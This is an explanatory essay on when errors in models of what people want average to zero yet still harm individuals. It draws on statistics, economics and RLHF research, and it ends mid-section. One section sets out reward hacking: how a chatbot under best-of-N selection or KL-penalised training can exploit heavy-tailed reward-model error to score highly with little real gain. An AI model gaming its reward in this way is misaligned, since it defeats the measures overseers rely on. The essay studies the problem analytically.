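# When errors in human modeling cancel on average but not for the individuals affected

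## What it means to say that errors cancel

A human model is a system's representation of what a person wants, or of how that person's behaviour reveals it. Recommender systems, chatbots and writing assistants all have one, whether engineers wrote it as a formula or trained it into a neural network. People seldom spell out their wishes, so a system has to infer them from clicks, ratings and past choices, and the inference is often wrong for a given person. Defenders of these systems often argue that the errors do little harm overall, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other.

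The simplest case is an assistant that has to judge how much detail each user wants. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, while another left the choice to personal taste in 53. People comparing the two disagreed about which was better. Suppose detail is measured on a scale from 1 to 10, and the error is the level the assistant supplies minus the level the user wanted. If the assistant supplies a 5, the error is +1 for a user who wanted a 4 and −1 for a user who wanted a 6.

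Errors in a human model cancel when the model overshoots about as often, and as far, as it undershoots. A system can meet this standard and still give every user the wrong amount of detail. The strongest argument for the standard is that nobody can expect a model to be right about everyone, but we can expect its errors to balance. If they do, users get the right level of detail on average, and making every answer a little longer or shorter would only add error. The remaining scatter shrinks as a share of the total as the number of users grows, and more data should reduce it further.

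### Where the argument comes from

The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards from a contest at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors had paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) took the median of the 787 guesses as the crowd's judgment, because a majority would consider any other figure too high or too low, and found it was within 1% of the true weight. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets, corrected some copying errors and found that the mean guess equalled the true weight of 1,197 lb. The individual guesses were less accurate. Their standard deviation was about 62 lb, a quarter were 1,162 lb or less, another quarter were 1,236 lb or more, and only one was exactly right. Prizes went to individual guesses, so the accuracy of the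 mean did not help any competitor win.

James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* opens with the ox and draws a general rule from it. Each guess contains some information and some error, Surowiecki writes in a passage that Kottke (2004) quotes in *Wisdom of Crowds*: "Subtract the error, and you're left with the information." The rule requires that the guessers have varied points of view, that they judge independently and from their own local knowledge, and that somebody combines their answers. The errors cancel when the answers are combined, and an assistant that serves each user on a separate estimate for that user never combines its estimates.

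Students of elections had a similar idea earlier. Miller (1996) traces to at least 1954 the observation that electorates seem to perform better than the voters who make them up. The economist Bryan Caplan calls the usual explanation the "Miracle of Aggregation". In *Majorities Against Utility*, Caplan (2008) describes it as the claim that even very ignorant voters can produce good government so long as their errors balance. If some underestimate the benefits of immigration and others overestimate them, politicians win by following the accurate belief in the middle. Caplan thinks the miracle fails because voters' errors mostly point the same way. His essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest items in the federal budget, against 14% who named Social Security. His other yardstick, the gap between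 the public and professional economists, is more open to dispute, and he concedes in the essay that experts have been wrong before. The two sides disagree about whether the errors average to zero, but both assume that an average of zero would be good enough. That is reasonable for an election, because everybody gets the same government.

Rational expectations, a modelling technique in economics, assumes that errors cancel over time rather than across a crowd. Thomas Sargent's article for Econlib, an online economics library, credits the idea to John Muth in the early 1960s. Under this theory, people who repeatedly forecast the same price adjust their rules to remove avoidable mistakes, so they still err, but not persistently in one direction. Each forecaster's own errors should therefore average to zero. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports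 that a vast empirical literature based on survey data has rejected this prediction.

Machine learning has its own version of canceling errors, and it is the one that bears most directly on models of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting chatbots to people's wishes, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which response people will prefer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled judgments. When annotators disagree, developers commonly take a majority vote. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine learning research tends to treat all disagreement as noise.

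The habit has sound arithmetic behind it. If fifteen annotators want the same thing and each independently picks the wrong response 30% of the time, a majority will be wrong on only about 5% of questions. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) builds a training method on this effect, which it calls the wisdom of crowds, and states that most of the crowd must share one underlying idea of good behaviour for it to work. If instead nobody makes mistakes but 30% of people prefer short answers, a panel of fifteen drawn from this population will vote against that preference about 95% of the time, and a bigger panel will push the figure towards 100%.

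Taste looks like the commoner reason. In two datasets of annotator judgments, Zhang and colleagues linked more than 75% of disagreements to such things as style or an unclear request, with length playing a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. They coded samples by hand, and a single disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages are rough. They are still a long way from what simple carelessness would produce. (Nor does pooling comparisons yield a plain average of tastes; the result is nearer to a Borda count, a voting rule based on rankings.)

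### Four claims in one

"The errors cancel" can mean any of these:

1. Errors average to zero.
2. Losses average to zero.
3. Nobody ends up worse off.
4. The result is acceptable.

People who have evidence for the opening claim often talk as if they had it for the whole list.

Loss means how much worse off a person is because the system acted on a mistaken model of that person. The user who got too much detail has to read through the excess, and the user who got too little has to ask again. Neither loss offsets the other. If the level of detail a user wants is the best one for that user, loss can never fall below zero, so losses can average to zero only if every one of them is zero. Nonzero losses can average to zero when an error moves something from one person to another. If a billing system overcharges 500 customers by £5 and undercharges 500 others by £5, the customers' money losses average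 to zero, although half of the customers are £5 poorer.

Whether anyone ends up "worse off" also depends on what the system is compared with. An answer with one point too many is worse than a perfect assistant's answer, but it may be much better than having no assistant at all. A defender of the system can therefore accept that every user loses relative to a perfect assistant and still argue that every user gains relative to having none. That is a good argument, but it depends on the value of the service, not on errors cancelling.

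Whether an arrangement is acceptable is a value judgment that cannot be settled by arithmetic. People accept many arrangements that leave somebody worse off, such as traffic rules. They may also reject one that harms nobody, for example because it keeps giving one group poor service that an easy fix would improve.

### Bias, variance and noise

Write *b* for the average error, which statisticians call the bias, and *d* for the distance of each person's error from that average. Every error is then *b* + *d*, and its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Take the average over everyone. The middle term vanishes, because the distances above and below the average sum to zero, and this remains:

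mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the average of the *d*² terms. The middle term cancels, but the variance remains and can be large even when the bias is zero. For Galton's competitors, the bias was zero and the variance was about 3,800 square pounds.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference between bias and noise using teams at a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*. One team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, which is bias. Another team's shots scatter around it, which is what they call noise, and noise squared is the variance in the equation above. The scattered shots still miss the target, even though they surround it.

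In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls how work with an insurance company led him to the subject after he had spent most of his career on biases. He asked how far apart two underwriters' quotes for the same client would be. People typically expect a difference of about 10%, but the measured figure was 55%. A quote that is too high loses the client to a competitor, and one that is too low may not cover the claims, so the company loses money from both kinds of error. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book on this point: "The different errors add up; they do not cancel out." Kahneman adds that the client has entered a lottery without signing up for it.

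The book sharpens the point with what it calls pattern errors. Two underwriters might each quote two clients. One quotes the first client 1 unit too high and the second client 1 unit too low, and the other does the reverse. Each underwriter's errors sum to zero, and so do the errors for each client. But all four quotes are wrong, and a client who buys from one underwriter never receives the offsetting quote from the other.

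By Hai-Jew's account, Kahneman and co-authors hold that the equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgments, because these have no true value. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman says that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. This distinction is harder to apply to human models. Two users who want different amounts of detail are not making errors, but an assistant's estimate of how much detail one of them wants can be wrong. The equation therefore applies to that estimate, at least if the user has a settled preference. The user may not have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to responses with no underlying preference, and in the latter case there is no true value to compare an estimate with.

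Prospect's *Signal failure*, a critical review, points out an odd consequence of the equation: if an insurer persuades all its actuaries to move to their average price, total error falls even when that average is wrong. This is mathematically correct, because the move removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. But it assumes that all the actuaries are pricing the same policy, whereas users do not all want the same answer.

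### A thousand users

Suppose an assistant estimates how much detail each of 1,000 users prefers, and each estimate is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. About 500 estimates will be too high and about 500 too low. The loss is the squared error.

If the company averages the estimates to set one common level, the errors nearly cancel. An exact split of 500 and 500 would leave no error in the average. A more typical split, such as 516 and 484, leaves the average off by 0.032, and the expected squared error of the average is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If the company instead serves each user on that user's own estimate, every user loses 1, even though the estimates and their average error are the same.

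The figure of 0.001 covers estimation error only. A common level also costs users whatever distance separates their own taste from the average, and this can outweigh everything that pooling saves:

| What the 1,000 users want | Average loss with one common level | Average loss with individual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All want 5 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 900 want 5, 100 want 8 | 0.811 | 1 |
| 500 want 4, 500 want 6 | 1.001 | 1 |
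| 500 want 3, 500 want 7 | 4.001 | 1 |

Pooling is more accurate on average when tastes vary less than the estimates err, but it may still serve a particular user badly. In the 900–100 case, the common level is about 5.3, and the loss is less than 0.1 for each of the 900 users but more than 7 for each of the other 100.

So far, the errors are unbiased across people, meaning that they average to zero over the population at one moment. They could still behave differently over time. If the assistant stores its estimate, a user whose level is estimated one point too high gets answers that are too long every day, and that user's average error stays at +1. If the assistant makes a fresh guess for each answer, with a fresh error, every user's errors tend to average out, and the model is unbiased for each person as well. The squared loss is 1 per answer in both cases, but anything that accumulates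 will differ. After 100 answers, the stored error has added up to 100 points in the same direction, while the fresh errors typically add up to a net error of about 10 points in one direction or the other.

Chew and colleagues make a similar distinction for annotators, between error that persists in a person across trials and temporary error, such as that caused by tiredness. In an example they borrow from survey research, a person who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another, and averaging the two reports gives the correct figure. If a second person watches none, averaging across the two people gives an hour and a half, which describes neither. Telling these cases apart requires repeated answers and a record of who gave them, but Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically omit annotators' identifiers.

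### Where cancellation is sound

Pooling works when many people judge the same quantity and one decision follows. In a conversation in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that having twelve underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. He is right that the bias remains however many underwriters there are, but "eliminate" is a little strong. If their errors are independent, averaging twelve judgments cuts the standard deviation to about 29% of its original value, and averaging four halves it.

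Cancellation is also safe when only the total matters. A company deciding how much computing capacity to buy needs to know how much text its users will want altogether. If 1,000 users want level 5 on average, the true total is 5,000 points, and a thousand independent one-point errors typically leave the forecast off by about 32 points, or 0.6%. The company loses almost nothing on its order, but if it used the same estimates to set each user's answers, it would miss every user's preferred level by one point. Even the total is safe only if a shortfall costs about as much as an equal surplus saves, nobody has selected the users for their high estimates, and the errors don't come from one shared flaw.

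## Mathematical results on when errors that average to zero still do damage

The company's order for computing capacity is nearly right because overestimating one user by a point and underestimating another by a point have equal and opposite effects on the bill. Few consequences of misjudging people are this symmetric. The mathematics of the asymmetric cases is mostly old, and much of it needs only a line or two of algebra.

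### Curvature

A user who wants level 5 loses nothing at 5, a little at 6 and a good deal more at 7. The graph of this loss bends upwards, and for any such graph the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss at the average error. This is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If *L*(*e*) is the loss from an error *e*, and E stands for the average over everyone,

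E[*L*(*e*)] ≥ *L*(E[*e*])

When errors average to zero, the right-hand side is the loss for someone the model gets exactly right, which is zero, while the left-hand side is the loss people actually suffer.

How much they lose depends on how sharply the graph bends. Near the right level, a smooth loss is approximately *L*(0) + *L*′(0)*e* + ½*L*″(0)*e*². The first term is zero because the right level costs nothing, and the second is zero because the graph is flat at its lowest point. Only the squared term remains, and for errors that average to zero it gives

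expected loss ≈ ½ × curvature × variance

where the curvature is *L*″(0). Squared loss has a curvature of 2, so the expected loss equals the variance, which is how each of the thousand users came to lose 1. Economists' formula for the cost of a tax that shoppers misjudge contains a variance term for the same reason.

This approximation also provides the best defence of imperfect human models. If the errors shrink from one point to a tenth of a point, the loss falls from 1 to 0.01. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory on this in 1985. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* recounts that they defined behaviour as "near rational" if a person loses only a second-order amount by responding imperfectly to a shock, meaning an amount proportional to the square of the shock. A shock of 5% would then cause a loss on the order of a quarter of 1%. By this argument,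 an assistant that is slightly wrong about everyone is hardly worth fixing.

Errors a tenth of the size do about a hundredth of the harm when the errors are small, the loss is smooth and the system would otherwise be at the optimum. This advantage disappears if the loss is not smooth. If an assistant books a taxi to the station, every minute too early adds a minute of waiting, so errors a tenth of the size cause a tenth as much waiting.

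Errors can harm individuals more when the starting point is already away from the optimum. Suppose a company's default gives two users answers that are two points too long, at a loss of 4 each, and the assistant then errs by +0.1 for one and −0.1 for the other. The first user's loss rises by 0.41 to 4.41, and the second's falls by 0.39 to 3.61. The average loss rises by only 0.01, which matches the defence's prediction, but each user's loss changes by about forty times that amount.

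The average can also mislead if people differ in how much they mind errors. Suppose half of the users have a loss curvature of 4 and an error variance of 4, and the other half have a value of 1 for both. Taking half the product of the average curvature and the average variance gives an expected loss of about 3.1, but the true expected loss is 4.25.

Akerlof and Yellen assumed an economy in which firms have some power over prices and pay above the going wage to get better work. If a fraction of the firms follow a near-rational rule of thumb, changes in the money supply have first-order effects on the economy, even though each of those firms suffers only a small, second-order loss. A mistake can therefore do much more harm to everyone else than to whoever makes it.

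### Thresholds and lopsided stakes

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg and anything above 120 mg is toxic. A dosing program's errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. If their standard deviation is 10 mg, 2.3% of patients get a toxic dose. If it is 20 mg, 15.9% do. The average dose is 100 mg in both cases, but doubling the standard deviation multiplies the number of toxic doses by about seven. In general, the share of people above the threshold is 1 − Φ(*c*/*s*), where *c* is the distance from the average to the threshold, *s* is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

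More scatter can also help when the typical person is already on the wrong side of the line, because random error moves some people back across it. If the program mistakenly aims at 130 mg, 84% of patients are over the line with a standard deviation of 10 mg, but only 69% are with 20 mg.

Often there is no sharp threshold, but errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. An unbiased estimate is then the wrong one to act on. Suppose each milligram too much does harm *a* and each milligram too little does harm *b*. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, the expected harm is about 0.4(*a* + *b*)*s*, which is 40 when *a* is 9, *b* is 1 and *s* is 10 mg. The program minimizes expected harm by aiming low enough that the chance of an overdose is *b*/(*a* + *b*), or 10%. Here that means aiming at about 87 mg, which reduces the expected harm to 17.5.

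The deliberate bias changes who bears the errors. With an unbiased program, half of the patients get too much and half too little. With the low target, 90% get too little so that only 10% get too much. Most patients would probably choose the biased program in advance, even though its errors don't average to zero. Similar choices arise in modeling what people want. An investment program that overestimates a client's tolerance for risk may lead the client to panic and sell at the bottom of the market, while an underestimate costs some growth.

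### Picking the highest score

The errors discussed so far do not depend on how the system uses its estimates. Many systems score several options and act on the one with the highest score. This changes which errors matter, because a high score usually reflects both a good option and an error in that option's favor. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who always takes the highest-scoring option should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased.

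Take ten equally good options, each with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is then the largest of ten errors. Its expected value is

∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

with *n* = 10 and φ the normal density, which works out at 1.54 standard deviations. For three options the figure is 0.85, and for thirty it is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also notes. A thousand options would take it to 3.2. The ten errors still average to zero, but the system acts on only one of them.

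Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced a column of figures from a faulty simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper stated. At two standard deviations apart, the corrected figure is 0.21, up from 0.05.

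If ten options are equally good, the user gets an equally good one whichever wins, and overrating the winner does damage only if someone acts on the inflated score, for example by paying extra. When the options differ, the user can also lose directly by getting a worse one. In the case with true values one standard deviation apart, the best option wins only 73% of the time, so the average loss from wrong picks is at least 0.27 standard deviations.

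Uneven noise makes this worse. For example, a system may correctly score nine responses that are worth exactly 0 to a user, while its score for an unfamiliar tenth, worth −1, has a standard deviation of 2. The tenth response then gets the highest score 31% of the time because its score is so noisy. More data about the other nine would not help.

Smith and Winkler recommend the standard Bayesian remedy, which treats each score as evidence and moves it towards the value expected beforehand. If true values vary as much as the errors do, each score should move halfway to the prior average. Noisier scores move further, so the unfamiliar tenth response would win less often.

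For human models, the remedy has a price. The prior usually comes from other people. Say the levels of detail that users want average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 as well. A user who wants 8 will get an estimate of 8 on average before the correction and 6.5 after it. The correction reduces squared error over the population, and it gives this user a persistent error that more users will never remove. (More observations of the same user would.)

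The best way to correct a winner's score also depends on how similar the options are, which nobody knows for certain beforehand. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares methods for experiments in which an analyst picks the best treatment and then estimates its value. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value, performs best when the treatments are similar, while resampling methods often do well when they differ moderately.

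### Heavy-tailed error in a reward model

Chatbots run into the optimizer's curse through a technique called best-of-*N*. The chatbot writes *N* responses to the same request, and the user sees only the one that a reward model scores highest. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true quality of the chosen response can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout as *N* grows. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise followed by a fall. Which pattern occurs depends a good deal on how often the reward model makes enormous mistakes.

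Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out the mathematics for training. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward (the score that training pushes up) as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the error. Developers normally limit the damage from *X* by penalising the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure this drift using KL divergence, in units called nats.

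Whether the penalty works depends on the tail of the distribution. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa and co-authors prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the original chatbot, there are ways of behaving that give an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

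Their construction makes responses that score above a very high threshold *t* happen with probability *c*/*t*. The average score then rises by at least about *c*. The drift is roughly (*c*/*t*) × log(1/*q*), where *q* is the original chance of such a response. With a heavy tail, log(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the drift approaches zero as *t* increases. The calculation below uses *c* = 1 and three tails.

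| Original chance of a score above *x* | Drift if 1% of responses score above 100 | Drift if 0.1% score above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*x*³ (heavy) | 0.08 nats | 0.013 nats |
| *e*⁻ˣ (light) | 0.94 nats | 0.99 nats |
| Normal (light) | 50 nats | 500 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, a chatbot can behave normally 999 times in 1,000, produce one response with an extremely high score, and incur almost no penalty. If the true values have a light tail, so that the extreme scores come from *X*, users end up no better off than with the original chatbot. Kwa and co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart and add that it is only one possible result of training.

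If *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value of responses rise without limit. This result depends on independence, and zero-mean error is not enough to replace it. Kwa and co-authors show this with a standard normal *V* and an error that averages zero at every level of *V*. The error has a variance of 4 when *V* is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero elsewhere.

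Suppose the system now selects only responses that score above 6. A response with a true value above 6 turns up about once in a billion draws, but a middling response with a large error turns up more than a million times as often. Kwa and co-authors say the average true value approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It should approach 1, because the better responses within the middle range need slightly smaller errors to pass, but their point still holds. However strict the selection, the system ends up with responses no better than ones it could find in a sixth of random draws, even though every error was light-tailed and unbiased.

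Kwa and co-authors tested whether two open reward models were heavy-tailed, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a Llama chatbot, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required 13 nats to raise average reward by about 0.02, which is very little gain for a system trying to cheat. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Earlier experiments had also found that chatbots got worse under heavy optimization, which Kwa and co-authors attribute to errors that depend on true quality.

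*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens when the error depends on the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting on the proxy keeps improving the goal even if the two are correlated. With a goal variance of 4, an error variance of 1 and no correlation, each additional point of proxy score brings an average gain of 0.8 points in the goal. In another case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to go with low true values. For one setting of the tail, raising the required score tenfold cuts the average true value to a hundredth of what it was. The error in this example is always positive, but subtracting its mean would make it unbiased without changing the ranking of responses or the damage. The average true value falls faster here when the error has a lighter tail, which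 complicates the conclusion of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that relative tail thickness is the main determinant.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to best-of-*N*, assuming true quality has an upper limit. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model can be accurate on almost all responses and still fail on the ones that get selected. If the errors are independent of quality and normal, the winner's quality keeps improving towards the best possible as *N* grows. If they are independent but have exponential tails, the improvement levels off, and if they are independent but heavy-tailed, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random pick. But if the errors are normal and vary most for bad responses, the winner can end up *worse* than a random pick, for the same reason as in the example of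 the unfamiliar tenth response.

They then looked for such failures in 65 pairings of 13 reward models with five tasks, using 32 responses per prompt. In only six of the 65 pairings were responses in the top eighth of scores correct less often than average, and all six involved the same programming test. With two of the reward models, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points.

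Kwa and co-authors had also tested a Starling-7B reward model and found its scores approximately normal on chatbot text. A light tail in the scores is evidently weak evidence of safety. Gui and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way. They found that the spread of the top scores predicted failures worse than chance, while plain ranking accuracy did about as well as their own, more elaborate measure. That should worry anyone who tunes selection by the shape of the scores alone, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes, although Gui and colleagues lacked the data for a direct comparison.

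In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes a system more heavily for making any particular response far likelier than before. They prove that the proxy reward can then rise only by a limited amount, for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, they made the tails heavy artificially by raising the scores to powers of up to 10, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. Quality rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. However, the theorem only limits how much the proxy reward can rise, and does not ensure that the user benefits.

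A gentler method is to choose at random among the high scorers, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In these models, a larger *N* had increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Choosing at random helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

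### Errors that move together

Averaging many errors helps only as far as they are independent. Suppose there are *n* errors, each with variance *s*², and any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

variance of the average = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

When 100 errors are uncorrelated (*n* = 100, *r* = 0), their average has 1% of the variance of a single error. When the correlation between each pair is *r* = 0.5, the average has 50.5%, slightly more than the 50% for two independent errors. Adding more errors never brings it below 50%.

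Suppose first that the *n* errors are an assistant's errors about one user on *n* occasions. Then *r* is the share of the variance that stays the same for that user across occasions, so the stored estimate from the previous section has *r* = 1 and the fresh guess has *r* = 0. With *r* = 0.5 and errors of standard deviation 1, the accumulated error after 100 answers is typically about 71 points, which is much closer to the 100 points for the stored estimate than to the 10 for the fresh guess.

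Persistence doesn't change the average squared loss, but it concentrates the loss on fewer people. Over 100 answers, users lose 100 points on average whatever *r* is. If the errors are normally distributed and independent across answers, 5% of users lose more than about 124 points. If the errors are fully persistent, 5% lose more than 384, while a quarter lose about 10 or less. The average loss per answer shown on a dashboard would be the same in both cases.

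The formula also applies when one model serves *n* people at the same time. In this case, *r* is the part of the variance that comes from a shared flaw. A typical shared flaw is a mistaken assumption about how choices reveal wants, which affects every estimate. Theorists have derived bounds on how far off the inferred reward can be as a result. With a million users and *r* = 0.5, the average error across users has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.001 if the errors were independent.

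Here, "averages to zero" means that the errors cancel across all the models the company might have trained, but it ships only one. In about a third of those possible models, the errors across the whole user base average more than 0.7 points in one direction. An auditor of the model in use would rightly call that bias. People affected by one model therefore learn very little from the claim that its training method is unbiased.

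One advantage of shared error is that an auditor can measure it and the company can then correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with a million unrelated mistakes. Until then, it affects everyone at the same time, and switching to a competitor helps only if the competitor's model errs differently, which has to be measured.

The formula also limits what developers can expect from combining several reward models. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal, partly because averaging reduces variance. But averaging five proxies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 still leaves 60% of the variance, mostly from errors the proxies share.

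### When zero-mean error is harmless

A total is safe under the same conditions as the order for computing capacity: losses are proportional to errors, nothing is selected based on the estimates, and the estimates share no flaw. If the loss is curved but smooth and the errors are small, the damage is also small, but not zero.

A particular person is protected only if the errors also average to zero over that person's own decisions, there are enough decisions for the errors to cancel, and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

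A savings app could meet all these conditions. Suppose it moves £50 a week from a user's current account into savings, and each week it moves a pound too much or too little, at random. After 100 weeks the user has saved £5,000, give or take about £10, and can correct the difference with one transfer. But if the current account were within a pound of its overdraft limit, moving a pound too much could trigger a £25 fee, and moving a pound too little the next week would not reverse it.

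## Fairness theory on who bears symmetric errors

The savings app makes the same kind of error for all its users, but many systems measure some people more accurately than others. Economists worked out some of the consequences in the 1970s, while trying to explain why employers who did not dislike black or female workers might still treat them differently.

An employer who cannot cheaply find out what each applicant can do may use race or sex as a shortcut, which economists call statistical discrimination. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares this employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at the hotel. The traveller will miss some good dinners, but the rule makes sense if checking restaurants is expensive and the hotel's is probably worse. Phelps mostly considered employers who believe that one group is less able on average,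 and added only briefly that test scores might also be less reliable for one group than for the other.

### Equal averages, unequal measurement

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, made unequal reliability the centre of their own models. Two groups of workers have the same average ability. Each worker takes a test, and the score is the worker's true ability plus a random error that averages zero. A sensible employer applies Smith and Winkler's correction and moves the score towards the group average:

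predicted ability = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

The reliability, γ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in ability.

Suppose ability averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The test's errors have a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 10 in the second, so γ is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| True ability | Average prediction in the first group | Average prediction in the second group |
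|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 40 |

If the employer pays workers according to these predictions, both groups earn the same on average, and the errors average to zero within each group. But the errors are still biased for nearly every person. In the second group, a worker with an ability of 70 can expect a prediction 10 points too low, and one with an ability of 30 can expect a prediction 10 points too high. If the worker with an ability of 70 applies to another employer who gives a similar test, the expected shortfall is 10 points again.

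Aigner and Cain don't regard this as discrimination against the second group, because its average pay matches its average ability. They say discrimination among individuals within a group is inevitable as long as tests are imperfect. They also argue that a law requiring equal pay for equal scores would not change a group's overall position, because losses at one end of the scale would offset gains at the other. This version of the cancellation defence, applied to groups, is correct about the group's total pay, but it doesn't help the able worker. Phelps had ended on a similar point, that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

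Balanced errors can conceal even more when the groups' averages differ, because equally able workers then get different predictions on average. Suppose worse schooling has left one group with an average ability of 46 instead of 50, and γ is 0.5 for both. A worker with an ability of 60 gets an average prediction of 55 in one group and 53 in the other. The gap is 2 points at every level of ability, yet the errors still average to zero in each group. Aigner and Cain think employers judge averages correctly in the long run, but they still call this inequality "profoundly disturbing".

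### Risk aversion and cut-offs

The equal pay in the table depends on an employer who cares only about expected ability. Aigner and Cain also consider a risk-averse employer, who values a worker at

predicted ability − *k* × variance of true ability around the prediction

where *k* measures how much the employer dislikes uncertainty. The variance is the original variance of ability times (1 − γ), which comes to 20 in the first group and 50 in the second. If *k* is 0.1, the employer deducts 2 points from everyone in the first group and 5 from everyone in the second, and average pay becomes 48 and 45. The two groups are equally able and the prediction errors still cancel, but the second group now pays for their spread.

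Aigner and Cain had evidence for the premise that tests can be less reliable for one group, since research had found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. But they doubted that risk aversion explained much of the pay gap, which was perhaps 10% to 30% for workers with the same schooling. Large firms can absorb a few hiring mistakes, the employers who mind risk least should bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a big enough pay penalty would make it profitable to develop better tests. Under the model, the noisily measured group should also earn *more* than the other at low scores, and they knew of no data showing this. Lang and Lehmann later reviewed the field in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* and found that no single theory could yet explain the main racial differences in both wages and employment.

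A cut-off can produce a gap between the groups even without risk aversion. Suppose the employer hires everyone with a predicted ability of at least 60. About 16% of each group have that ability, but the employer hires 13% of the first group and 8% of the second. A worker with an ability of 70 has a 93% chance of a job in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. More error put more patients over the line in the drug dose example in the previous section, but a noisier test puts fewer workers over it here, because the employer allows for the noise by moving every prediction closer to the average. For the same reason, a lenient cut-off of 40 gives jobs to more of the second group (92%) than of the first (87%).

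Aigner and Cain give an extreme example in which the test is perfect for white workers and useless for black workers, and the employer hires only people predicted to be above average. The employer then hires half of the white applicants and none of the black applicants. Aigner and Cain thought the cut-off model fitted college admissions better than the labour market. It also fits any system with a few desirable places to fill.

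### A benevolent recommender

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies how noisy measurement affects people with unusual tastes. A share α of users, less than half, prefer minority content, and the rest prefer majority content. The recommender's only objective is to give users what they prefer, but it cannot observe a user's type and relies on a noisy signal, such as clicks. It then shows one item, which is worth 1 to the user if it matches their type and 0 otherwise.

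The best policy is to show minority content whenever the signal makes the user at least 50% likely to be in the minority. Haupt first proves that, across all possible kinds of noise, the share of users who see minority content can be anything from zero to 2α. It is zero if the signal is useless, because majority content is then always the better guess. It cannot exceed 2α because at least half of the users who see minority content must belong to the minority.

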